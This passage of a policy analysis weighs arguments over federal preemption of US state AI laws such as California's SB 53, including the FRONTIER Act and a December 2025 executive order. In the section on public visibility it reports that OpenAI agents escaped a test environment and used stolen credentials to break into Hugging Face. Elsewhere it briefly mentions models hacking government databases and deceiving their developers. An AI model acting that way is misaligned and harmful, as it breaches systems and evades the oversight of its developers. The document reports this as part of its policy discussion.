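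California's defenders can also point out that Congress can override the state whenever it agrees on a law. By Perault and Ramaswamy's count, states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024 and Congress enacted none. a16z sees this as evidence that Congress needs to act, but it also helps explain why California passed its own laws without waiting for Congress.

### Competition with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing, "It is pass/fail versus China." Cruz has warned that a Chinese victory in AI could lead to a world order based on "surveillance and coercion." Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, said in Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

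In June 2026, Sacks said that the United States led China in AI by six to nine months and that overregulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). With a lead that short, a rule that delayed every new model by several months would be serious.

But a national rule could slow American developers more than California's rules do, depending on what it requires. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried in September 2026 to pass a bill that would give a federal board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). California's SB 53 has no waiting period, so a developer can publish its transparency report and release the model on the same day.

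Perault and Ramaswamy reply that paperwork can slow a company indirectly. They argue that mandatory assessments of catastrophic risk could draw staff away from more routine safety problems, and that companies might hold back useful products because the assessments cover risks but not benefits. This is plausible for a small company but less convincing for the large developers that must assess catastrophic risk under SB 53, since they have far more staff and many already published similar information.

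### Rules that alter truthful output

The December 2025 order singles out state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs." Its supporters mainly have in mind laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Suppose a bank's model predicts loan defaults accurately but rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. If the law penalizes that difference, the developer might adjust the scores to reduce it, which could make the predictions less accurate.

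Sacks has called the result of such laws "woke AI." His best-known example is Google's Gemini, which generated images of historical figures, including George Washington, as people of other races. Google released that feature before Colorado's governor signed the AI Act, so the law cannot have caused those images. Sacks could still argue that a company can correct its own mistake, as Google did, but cannot opt out of a state law.

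It is also hard to decide which outputs are truthful. A loan score is a forecast, and if the bank's past decisions were biased, a model trained on them may be wrong about the people it rejects. In that case, changing the scores could make them more accurate.

The argument may have had force against Colorado's original act, which the state has since replaced, but it has little to do with the main California laws. SB 53 and AB 2013 require companies to publish information about their models and do not dictate the models' output. SB 243 restricts what chatbots produce, but its restrictions concern self-harm and sexual content.

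A national rule would not necessarily protect truthful output either. MRC Free Speech America notes concern in some states that a future Democratic administration could use a federal standard for its own purposes. A bad rule would then apply in all fifty states.

### One rule or no rule

Cruz's 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without setting national safety rules for developers, so critics objected that it would provide no national standard at all. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that such proposals amounted to "AI Amnesty." Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, similarly said the December order did nothing about the harms that AI systems cause.

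Supporters reply that ordinary law would still apply. INCOMPAS's *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), a statement from an internet industry association, cites a law firm's view that the moratorium would leave generally applicable laws in force. Cruz said that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This answer is reasonable for fraud, but less so for catastrophic risk. No general law requires a developer to publish a safety framework or to report that a model has deceived it.

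Another reply is that a moratorium gives Congress time to write national rules. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. Congress passed that act in 1998 as a temporary ban on certain state and local internet taxes, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Congress never created a federal tax to replace the banned ones, so the precedent suggests that a temporary ban can become permanent without a federal replacement.

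By late 2025, a16z was asking for more than a pause. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. Developers of the more powerful models would also have to publish a few basic facts:

- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
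- its intended uses, and the types of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

The a16z list is close to the basic transparency report that SB 53 already requires of every frontier developer. The main disagreement is over SB 53's other duties, which the list omits, including safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports.

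### How the case changed in 2026

By September 2026, reports of AI models hacking into government databases were increasingly common, according to Roll Call, and the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for regulation (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Some supporters of a single national rule now accepted that it should include safety duties.

Cruz changed his position the most. Before 2025, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he warned in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* that federal regulation would harm innovators and help China. He is now working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not published the draft, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays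 a Reuters account of it. According to that account, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

That would go well beyond SB 53, which gives California no power to block a release. Critics could no longer say Cruz wanted to replace state rules with nothing. But the draft would still override state AI laws, and on 29 September Cruz stopped the Senate from passing Warner's bill, another proposal for federal oversight, by unanimous consent. He said the bill gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges," and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

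Cato's position is similar, though it wants lighter duties. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute." After the November elections, Londono suggested in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that Democratic demands for regulation and the threat of Trump's veto could together produce a light-touch law.

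Trump's position changed less. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he and technology executives signed a joint safety commitment whose steps might later be written into law, according to Roll Call. For the time being, it left the companies responsible for developing their own technology safely.

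Sacks continued to oppose new federal controls. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told the two companies they could slow down if they were worried, but should stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Product liability, which lets people sue over injuries from defective products, is mostly state law in the United States. Relying on it would leave AI companies subject to fifty liability systems, although Sacks had earlier objected to their facing fifty sets of regulations.

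## The case for keeping state laws

Most defenders of state AI laws also want Congress to regulate AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter the House of Representatives in January and wants "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). But he opposes broad preemption, as do many attorneys general, many legislators of both parties, and groups that work on child safety or catastrophic risk.

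### Override without replacement

Wiener's main complaint is that Congress would block state AI rules without passing its own. In a February 2026 speech he called that position "absurd," according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). He pointed out that Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law or rules to protect minors on social media. The 2025 moratorium fits his description, since it would have blocked SB 53 without a federal replacement.

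The argument gets weaker if Congress offers federal protections in exchange for overriding state laws. On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators objected to the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released that month. In a letter organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they wrote that it would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections."

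That was only partly right. The draft included transparency rules for the largest developers and let state attorneys general enforce them. More than 130 groups acknowledged this in their letter opposing the draft, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The legislators' criticism was stronger on other subjects, such as training models on copyrighted works. According to the groups, the draft would have stopped states from legislating on many issues it did not address.

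The groups also complained that the draft would not make any company's product safer. But SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law too, so Californians would lose little immediate protection if Congress replaced it with equally strict disclosure duties. The state would, however, lose the ability to pass stricter rules later, which is why the groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, is more willing to give up state rules. In a late 2025 letter to congressional leaders (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*), he opposed a broad moratorium but accepted that a robust federal law could preempt state regulation in most areas, if state attorneys general could enforce it. By September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that doing so might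 take a while.

### Consumer protection and public safety

States have a general authority, known as the police power, to protect people's health, safety and welfare. It is the basis for many state laws, including those on fraud and dangerous products, and defenders of state AI laws see regulating AI as another use of it. In a November 2025 letter to Congress, 36 attorneys general cited state laws on explicit deepfakes, deception of voters, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

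This tradition does not prevent Congress from taking over a subject, as it did with airline fares. It is an argument about who should regulate, and it supports SB 243 more than SB 53. Residents who lose money to a scam can complain to their own attorney general, who already has a consumer protection office, whereas an engineered pandemic would spread beyond the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy proposed letting states police harmful uses while Congress regulates how companies develop models. The 130 groups reply that the two are hard to separate. To stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, they argue, a company has to train it not to, so opponents can attack almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about development. They cite AB 1064, a California bill that would have restricted the deployment of AI systems that endanger children. Critics still objected that companies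 would have to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated." The groups' argument is weaker when a company can comply without changing the model, for instance by telling users that a chatbot is AI.

The groups also worry about the cost of arguing the point in court. An attorney general with a limited budget might drop a good case rather than spend years litigating against some of the world's richest companies. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and other AI risks, predicted a "chilling effect" from the December 2025 order for much the same reason, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. States kept legislating after the order, though on narrower subjects.

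### States as laboratories

In their June 2026 letter, the 203 legislators called states "laboratories of democracy." The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Other states can copy a rule that works, and a state's mistake affects fewer people than a federal one would.

States have been quick to revise their AI laws, as California did with SB 243 and Colorado with its AI Act. But legislators made these changes before they had results, so the laws were not really experiments. Colorado's original act had not taken effect, and chatbot operators have yet to file their first annual reports under SB 243. Wiener himself said in February that it was too soon to judge SB 53.

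Brandeis's phrase also raises a problem, because California's laws can affect the rest of the country. Wiener concedes that the state has an "outsized impact" on technology and told Mission Local (2026) that ideally there would be federal AI standards. How much this matters depends on the law. If SB 53 leads a company to publish its safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too, and the products they use stay the same. They have more reason to object if a California law changes how a model answers their questions. Companies can sometimes avoid that by changing the product only for Californians, as they could with SB 243's break reminders.

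Another objection is that fifty states experimenting separately could produce fifty different rules. The 130 groups answer that this patchwork "has not materialized," because legislators have deliberately harmonized the few regulatory bills that have passed. This is partly true, since New York and Illinois have passed frontier transparency laws similar to SB 53. But states experiment less when they copy one another more closely.

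Some people who don't side with the industry accept that differences between state laws are a burden. Weiser warned of "a patchwork quilt of obligations," and State Senator Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat undeterred by the December order, said he understood why state-by-state regulation would burden companies, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Smart Cities Dive that many states are trying to solve similar problems, but companies need time to understand how the states' laws differ.

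### What the public can see

Critics of SB 53 say it lets companies "grade their own homework." Wiener replies that publication lets "the public and experts and everyone else" do the grading. Without state laws like SB 53, no American law would require frontier developers to tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk. Many developers would probably still publish something, but they could stop at any time.

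Some early evidence suggests that outsiders are paying attention. By February 2026, according to Route Fifty, OpenAI had had to deny claims that it violated SB 53. Outsiders can make and check such claims more easily when a company has to publish its commitments.

But SB 53 gives the public only a partial view, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to a state office. Some serious incidents may not have to be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to infiltrate Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack first, and OpenAI admitted within a week that its agents were responsible. This account comes from the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), which summarizes a letter from 26 attorneys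 general and mentions no injuries. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 probably would not have required a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the act's definition.

States may also lack the technical staff to use the information they receive. Regulators can't decide whether a company has followed its safety framework unless they understand how it tests for dangerous capabilities. Defenders of state laws partly concede this. The 26 attorneys general asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing, and Wiener wants "a real regulator" in Washington. They would add federal expertise to state enforcement without replacing it. That division of labor is reasonable, but it does not yet exist. The limited budgets that the 130 groups worry about would also make it hard to enforce SB 53 against a large developer.

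### The joint letters

Opponents of preemption have written to Congress repeatedly. The first letter from state legislators had almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. More than 130 organizations followed with a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) posted. For the legislators' second letter, the headline figure in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* is 290, but the party totals add up to 280. (The NDAA is the annual defense bill.)

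| Date | Signatories | What they opposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 260 state legislators from all 50 states: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats, 1 independent | The ten-year moratorium | Public Citizen |
| 30 June 2025 | More than 130 child-safety, consumer and other groups | A revised version of the moratorium | Senate Commerce Committee |
| 24 November 2025 | 280 state legislators from 43 states: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans, 1 independent | Preemption in the defense bill | MacKenzie |
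| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | A federal moratorium | National Association of Attorneys General |
| 11 December 2025 | 20 California legislators | Preemption and other limits on the state | GovTech |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 state legislators from 42 states | The Great American AI Act's preemption clause | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| 2026, undated | More than 130 groups | The Great American AI Act | Check My Ads |
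| 23 September 2026 | 26 attorneys general | Any preemption of state laws, while asking for federal rules | Illinois Attorney General |

The legislators' letters show that the opposition is geographically broad, but not that most legislators share it. The country has about 7,400 state legislators, so 280 signers are less than 4% of them. Some also signed more than once. According to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*, 51 people who signed in June 2026 had signed a year earlier.

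The attorneys general who signed in November 2025 are stronger evidence because they came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some who did not sign also opposed preemption. Arkansas's attorney general, for example, praised the removal of the 2025 moratorium, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

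Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said in December 2025 that he doubted Congress had the votes for preemption "because it is so unpopular with the public." Smart Cities Dive quotes the remark but cites no poll to support it. The results of any such poll would depend heavily on its wording, because someone might oppose a ban on state AI laws but support a national standard that replaced them. Both answers would be consistent with Weiser's position.

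### Why the coalition crosses party lines

Both Republican and Democratic states have AI laws that Congress could override. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people from unauthorized AI replicas, and Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky have safety rules for self-driving cars. The 130 groups say the June 2026 draft puts all of these laws at risk. Many conservatives also distrust large technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who has campaigned for online child safety and for Nashville's musicians, said that the 2025 moratorium could let those companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as TIME (2025) reports.

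Blackburn's record also shows how the coalition could split. She first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, with exceptions for her main concerns. Child-safety and consumer groups rejected it (Senate Commerce Committee, *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*), and she withdrew her support. She then led the effort to remove the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

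By December 2025, however, Senator Marsha Blackburn was proposing "one rulebook" for AI that would write Trump's executive order into law (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026, the technology think tank ITIF responded to reports that she was negotiating with the White House to preempt state AI laws in exchange for progress on child-safety and digital-replica bills (ITIF, 2026). She seems to have objected to losing particular protections rather than to preemption itself.

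Wiener has different priorities. He wants Congress to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, until there are strong safeguards. He also wants it to cap the computing power companies use for research and training. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group with substantial funding from Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Wiener says the group backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to pass AI regulation.

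A federal bill that spared child-safety and deepfake laws but overrode SB 53 could divide the coalition. None of the state laws listed in the attorneys general's November 2025 letter was aimed at catastrophic risk, and only 26 attorneys general signed the September 2026 letter on dangerous frontier models. Eleven states with Republican attorneys general, including Tennessee and Utah, joined the first letter but not the second, while Oklahoma's Republican attorney general joined only the second. Its signers also asked for much more, including international cooperation to pace AI development, so some who didn't sign may still oppose preemption.

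## The case for replacing only some state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want Congress to take over regulating how companies build frontier models. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, including laws on children, fraud and employment. Developers would get one set of safety rules and in return accept federal duties, which the 2025 moratorium did not include. OpenAI and Anthropic also prefer national rules for frontier safety, but they disagreed in 2025 about what California should do in the meantime.

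### Federal duties in exchange for override

Obernolte and Trahan published *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) with their June draft. They credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that for systems used in all fifty states, "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." They also wanted both parties to write the law so that it would survive changes of Congress and president.

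These are good reasons for federal duties, but a federal floor that let states keep stricter laws would also protect people in every state. The main reason to displace state laws is the cost of following "dozens of different legal regimes," and Obernolte and Trahan did not estimate that cost.

The exchange also has a political reason. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had wanted more oversight, so each gave something up.

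Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the federal duties could be more valuable than California's. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks and license the outside auditors who check developers' safety practices. Illinois also requires audits, but the company pays the auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients.

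All this depends on the Commerce Department using its powers, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns. The sponsors respond that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard, so the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). State enforcement would help if federal lawyers declined to sue, but not if the department wrote weak rules, because the attorneys general would be enforcing those same rules.

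Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, only partly meets that test. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) counts the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, while SB 53 counts either one only if it causes an injury or worse. OpenAI would therefore have been more likely to have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under the federal bill.

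But some companies would have fewer duties under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, and it would stop California from requiring one. The Act's requirement starts at $1 billion of AI spending, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

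### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it did either of two things:

- signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers;
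- made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

Lehane wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent requirements, which he said would help Chinese competitors because they were unlikely to obey state laws. He also argued that federal agencies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do," because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is true, but SB 53 requires companies to publish what they do and does not require California to test models. Lehane set no minimum content for the federal agreement that would replace these duties, so a company might have exchanged them for a testing agreement with no public disclosure. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have had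 little left to do.

The legislature accepted a much narrower version of the idea in SB 53, which allows a federal substitute only for incident reporting. After Newsom signed the act, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," if California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

OpenAI has since become more favorable to state rules. In August 2026 it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026), and wrote to Newsom in support of the children's chatbot bill that became Adam's Law (OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026)). Its support for a state law on children's chatbots fits the division that Obernolte and Trahan propose, but its request to strengthen SB 53 fits less well, unless OpenAI sees the act as a stopgap or a model for Congress.

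Anthropic treated SB 53 as something close to a stopgap from the start. When it endorsed the bill in September, Anthropic (2025) wrote that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level," but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It supported the bill mainly because the duties resembled what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did, and because competition might push them to do less without a legal requirement. Both reasons could apply equally well to a federal law. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, which would require little change from it and hold its rivals to similar practices.

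Newsom was also open to a federal replacement. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), he wrote that if national standards "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill," further action would be needed so that businesses don't face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He did not say California would repeal the act, and a weaker federal standard would not meet his condition.

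### Where development ends and use begins

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model, fine-tuning it, or deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened from deployment onward.

Many state laws are hard to classify this way, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. For example, some require developers to assess a system's risks before release because employers will later use it to choose among job applicants. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, whatever the state calls it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law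 barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that it displaced the sales ban because the ban in effect regulated those operations. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling models trained in a certain way would be a rule about training.

The July bill replaced the general line with a list. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The word "new" is unfortunate, since California could argue that SB 53 is older than the federal law and therefore not new. But the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. If a court agreed with the sponsors, the two approaches would probably have these effects:

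| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports | Displaces them | Displaces them |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Unclear | Leaves them in force |
| AB 2013's training data summaries | Displaces them | Leaves them in force |
| SB 243's notice that a chatbot is AI | Leaves it in force | Leaves it in force |
| Adam's Law's limits on simulated romance with children | Unclear | Leaves them in force |
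| Ordinary product liability | Leaves it in force | Leaves it in force |

AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data but not to change how they train. California could therefore call it a rule about what companies tell the public when they offer a product. Trahan's office classified it as a law regulating development and complained that it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That complaint is about cost and has little to do with whether the law regulates development or use.

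The June draft also offered little in exchange. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the federal transparency reports mentions intended uses and risk assessments, but not training data. The July bill covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 mostly concerns matters such as copyright and personal information, so it would probably remain in force.

Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft would have displaced chatbot laws. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. Bullock was less sure, because companies may have to change how they train or fine-tune a model to comply with some of these laws.

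Whether a state law regulates AI development could differ from one duty to another. Disclosures and break reminders need only a change to the app. To stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, an operator might use a filter, write new instructions for the model or fine-tune it. If only fine-tuning worked, the rule would look more like regulation of development. The law's validity could then depend on how well filters worked at the time, which would give companies that wanted to avoid the law a reason to say filters worked poorly.

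The July bill avoids this problem for children by expressly preserving state laws that protect minors, including laws on self-harm content and age verification. Rules for adult chatbot users would mostly survive because they fall outside the three listed areas. One possible exception is SB 243's annual report on crisis referrals. The bill's incident-reporting category includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," whether or not they could be catastrophic, and a developer that runs its own companion chatbot might argue that this covers the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* similarly warns that loose drafting could affect laws that protect patients and consumers.

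State product liability law can affect how developers build AI models even if no legislator tells them how to train those models. Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice and he sues its developer. If a jury finds the design defective, it is in effect deciding that the developer should have built the model differently. After a few such verdicts, the developer will probably change the design.

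Both bills preserve general liability law, but after *Geier*, a developer could still argue that a verdict obstructs the federal scheme, especially if a licensed auditor had approved its safeguards. AB 316, which stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy, applies only to AI, so it is not a general law. It would probably still survive because it governs a company's defense in court after someone has been harmed.

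The July bill would displace state liability law for auditors. If a model causes a catastrophe, people could not sue the licensed auditor who assessed it, except in federal court for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

### Floor or ceiling

Whichever subjects Congress takes over, it must decide whether states can add stricter rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling," leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Bullock also worries mainly about future laws. He expects states to pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny, and the June draft would have stopped many of them. Because Congress passes AI laws much less readily than states do, federal rules written in 2026 could stay in force long after they became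 inadequate.

A federal ceiling can also weaken existing state rules. New York and Illinois require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The June draft adopted California's deadline, so it would have given companies more time in the other two states.

One reply is to give the override an expiry date. The override in the June draft would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to "remain engaged." But three years is a long time in AI policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 about a year later. Congress could also keep extending the override, as it did with the ban on internet taxes. The July bill would override fewer state laws, but the override has no expiry date, which ARI says would restrict states permanently. ARI also objects that the override would begin at once, while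 the market for auditors would take years to develop.

Another reply is to let a federal agency update the rules, as Anthropic recommended when it endorsed SB 53. The July bill only partly does this. According to the sponsors' summary, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds that determine which developers must comply, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a company trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the federal duties might not apply. States could not require safety disclosures for it either, because the override covers AI models of any size.

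A floor would avoid these problems but leave differences between states in place. For frontier safety, those differences are fairly small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, cites laws and bills in five states as "signs of an emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks. Obernolte and Trahan's approach would therefore override some of the state laws that are most alike and preserve many that differ more. A company worried about fifty sets of chatbot and employment rules would get little relief from it.

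States could reduce the remaining duplication themselves. If New York and Illinois adopted clauses like SB 53's and all three states accepted the same federal standard, a developer could follow one incident-reporting rule. It would still face any differences in the states' other duties, and any of the states could later reverse its decision.

Congress could also pass the federal duties now and decide later whether to override state laws. The Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) urges lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption "derail legislation that is otherwise needed." Companies would then have to follow both federal and state rules.

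## Whether the president can displace state AI laws without Congress

The December 2025 order could not displace any state law by itself, so it directed federal agencies to sue states, put conditions on grants to states, and look for existing federal powers that might override state AI laws. At least two agencies missed the order's deadlines, and several of the legal theories behind it rely on powers that Congress has probably not given the executive branch.

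### The order's tasks and deadlines

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to stay dominant in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework." Officials must judge whether a state law conflicts with that one sentence, which gives them wide discretion over which laws to challenge.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Progress |
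|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general creates the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| 4 | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no list by spring 2026 |
| 5(a) | The Commerce Department sets the BEAD funding condition | 11 March 2026 | Unclear; the condition depends on the list |
| 5(b) | All agencies review their discretionary grants | None | Unclear |
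| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Not due until the list appears |
| 7 | The FTC explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Missed; proposal published on 1 July |
| 8 | White House advisers recommend legislation | None | Framework published on 20 March |

The Commerce Department's list matters most, because the BEAD condition applies only to states on it and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication. In the spring of 2026, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues reported in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department had not released the list. Broadband Breakfast also did not include such a list among the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws.

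The list must include state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and state laws that may compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. SB 53 and AB 2013 are both disclosure laws, so Commerce could list them on the second ground. Only a court can rule them unconstitutional, but listing them would expose California to the funding conditions.

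Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, compared the signed order with the draft that leaked in November 2025. The draft criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, but the signed order names only Colorado's law. Bullock thought the change made an attack on SB 53 somewhat less likely, though still probable.

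The legislative recommendation is the only part of the order with exceptions for particular subjects. The White House advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics, which the order leaves for later.

These exceptions do not restrict the Task Force or the funding conditions. The Justice Department could sue over SB 243 or Adam's Law without violating the order, even though the White House could not ask Congress to override their child safety rules. Some conservative commentators expected agencies to leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes so that they focus on children.

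The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so a company that wanted the Commerce Department's list could not sue for it under the order. Agencies must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law," so it does not authorize them to exceed their powers.

### The Justice Department's cases

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that its members come from the Justice Department's leadership offices, Civil Division and Solicitor General's office. The order suggests two arguments for the Task Force's lawsuits, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Task Force can also use any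 other legal ground.

The order allows the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge laws on the Commerce Department's list "if appropriate," as well as laws that are not on it. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* states that Commerce must first identify a law and refer it to the Task Force, but the order does not require this. The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act while the list was overdue.

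The Task Force does not appear to have sued over any California AI law, or to have joined a suit against one. The challenge to AB 2013 is xAI's own, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* makes clear. (xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI.) The Justice Department is known to have taken part in two cases against other states' AI laws, both of which xAI started:

| State law | xAI sued | The Justice Department's part | What happened |
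|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | 9 April 2026 | Moved to join the suit on 24 April | The court paused enforcement, and Colorado replaced the act |
| Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people | 27 July 2026 | Filed a statement of interest on 18 August | The court twice refused to block the ban |

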